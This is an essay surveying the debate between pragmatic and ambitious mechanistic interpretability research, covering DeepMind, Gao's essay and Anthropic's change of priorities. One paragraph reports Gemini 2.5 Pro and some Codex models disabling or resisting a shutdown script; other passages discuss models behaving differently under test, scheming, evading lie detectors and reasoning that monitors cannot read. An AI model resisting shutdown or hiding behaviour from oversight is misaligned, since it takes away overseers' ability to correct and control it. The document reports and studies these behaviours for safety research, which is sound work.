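Nanda, Engels and their colleagues at Google DeepMind have given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and now work on problems that they expect to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Drawing on cases such as Sonnet 4.5, they recommend choosing an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and then a proxy task that researchers can measure on current models. Suppressing test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 is one such task. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

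Researchers can also use a proxy task to test their understanding of a model. If they think they know why the model does something, they can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it.

They also advise trying simple methods first. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The explanation correctly predicted the effect of this change without using the model's activations. But it might not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex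 models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt.

The DeepMind team's year of work on SAEs shaped this position. They spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error for a given level of sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how much a partial improvement showed about what SAEs could do. They report learning little in the first six months about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation, and much more from practical tests, such as comparing SAE probes with ordinary ones. They concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it.

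Nanda, Engels and colleagues also give three reasons for expecting complete reverse-engineering to remain out of reach for now. Larger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, which means the error contains real information. Self-repair makes intervention results hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, so a behaviour may depend on far more than one pass through the network.

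Some researchers think a network contains some clear structure that drives the main aspects of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. They attribute past successes to the clear structure and say there has been little progress on the rest. They are willing to ignore the tail, or to limit how much harm it could do.

Despite the phrase "giving up", the team still wants some researchers to pursue complete reverse-engineering, but it thinks most people now choosing a project would achieve more with a practical task. It also wants researchers doing ambitious work to demonstrate its value through results on such tasks.

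### The ambitious case

Leo Gao defended the older goal four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself, not OpenAI. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging software with print statements. Each one shows only a little, so the programmer can easily form a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to be most useful when behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as when a model might be scheming.

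The comparison to a debugger assumes much of what researchers have yet to achieve. A debugger is informative because programmers named the variables, but the values inside a network have no names.

Gao's other main argument is that understanding will remain useful when AI systems change. AGI will probably look very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety method works can tell which changes might break it, whereas someone who found it by trial and error has no warning. The evidence on whether such knowledge carries over is mixed. Researchers first found induction heads in tiny attention-only transformers and then in much larger models, but a small change in design switched a network from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm.

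Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description and check whether the model still performs as well, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. He says the strictest versions of these tests give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually make them stricter. A circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier ones, so Gao wants the field to reward the extra rigour.

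A score of zero shows that the field still has much room to improve on its measures, but the dispute is over whether the weaker scores are useful. The DeepMind team also had a number that kept improving in 2024, and later decided they had learned little from it. Causal scrubbing is a better measure than reconstruction error because it tests claims about what each part computes. Researchers would still need to show that a rise from, say, 40% to 60% lets someone predict or prevent something they could not before.

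Gao plans to start with small models. His team's sparse circuits cannot scale to the most capable models, but he thinks better measures could lead to an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1. He expects that studying it would show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

One commenter on Gao's essay adds that pragmatic methods may stop working because people use them. If developers train a model to avoid triggering a detector, they also reward any change that hides the behaviour from it. The commenter expects a fuller explanation to be less vulnerable to this, because developers could find and correct the cause of the behaviour. Nobody can test this on a large model yet, because no such explanation of one exists.

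Cammarata argued more optimistically in October 2026 that networks were never as tangled as the field believed. If he is right, researchers can study neurons and their connections directly, without first separating out hidden features, and AI agents can run the experiments at scale. Thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was fine. Thezvi considers the work important but does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

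### How much detail an answer needs

Some critics think that full understanding is impossible in principle. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that complex systems cannot be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to understand.

Whether this is true depends on what needs compressing. A model that can name the capital of every American state must store each one, and no explanation can make that list much shorter. But Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies the state and then retrieves its capital, a procedure that someone can understand without memorising the list. Still, a simple task does not guarantee a simple network, as ARC found with its network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers.

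A commenter on Gao's essay makes the objection more precise. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about an AI system, the person would have to keep in mind all the detail the system has absorbed about the world, which nobody can do. Gao might reply that the person only needs to look up the details relevant to each question. But to be certain of an answer, the person must also rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make it wrong, and that requires considering all the detail. The commenter sees little reason to call the research ambitious if Gao settles for answers that are only probably right, and adds that self-repair and negative heads make even those answers hard to get.

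The middle step of this argument is convincing for claims such as "this model will never deceive its users", which one rare mechanism could make false. It is less convincing for claims about a particular answer. For example, swapping Texas for California inside Haiku gave good evidence about how the model reached one answer, regardless of what else the network contained. But many safety questions are of the first type, because developers want to know what a model will do in situations they have not tried.

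ARC plans to have an algorithm read the explanation, which avoids the limit on human memory. The explanation must still account for every part of the network that could matter.

Another of Gao's readers asks whether different parts of the data might need different explanations. This is plausible, because Rai and colleagues found circuits that they could not transfer between versions of a task. Researchers could then explain every case they had examined and still not know which explanation applied to a new one.

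### Whether practical tests can mislead

Proxy tasks can also lead researchers away from their goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. They recommend regularly asking how a proxy task might differ from the real problem, and testing methods on different data. The hidden-goal audit needed such a check because searching for suspicious documents solved part of the exercise but might not help find a real hidden goal.

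A commenter on the post objects to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. The discovery of induction heads partly supports this. It came from tiny models that solved no practical problem, but Potts points out in his reply to sceptics that it proved useful for designing other models. Successful examples do not show how often open-ended research leads nowhere, however. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and recommends a time limit, often two weeks, after which they look for a task that can confirm what they found.

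Their best example does not fit this advice perfectly. They describe Lindsey's team as exploring freely until it understands what is happening, then using objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Sonnet 4.5 result is therefore better evidence for testing a finding on a practical problem than for letting such a problem guide the research from the start.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, a year after the exchange between the DeepMind team and Gao, Anthropic announced a similar change. Lindsey writes that his team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

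Developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. If this trend continues, there may be fewer cases like the Gemini shutdown investigation, where reading the reasoning was enough.

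Anthropic's other reasons are closer to its daily work. After the security incidents, it needed to find out why its models had misbehaved and explain this to the public. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. But it no longer assumes that an explanation must start from the smallest components, and now studies models at several levels of abstraction. Anthropic's Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders already work this way.

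*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the commentary site Astral Codex Ten, describes a wider change of this kind. It recounts how researchers gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything, and how the field has since begun to feel exciting again, with a long list of different methods. Methods used for monitoring do not all have to explain the model, but researchers have to show that they detect misbehaviour the model does not put into words. In AuditBench, tools for reading activations helped least with the models that were hardest to audit, which is a reason for caution.
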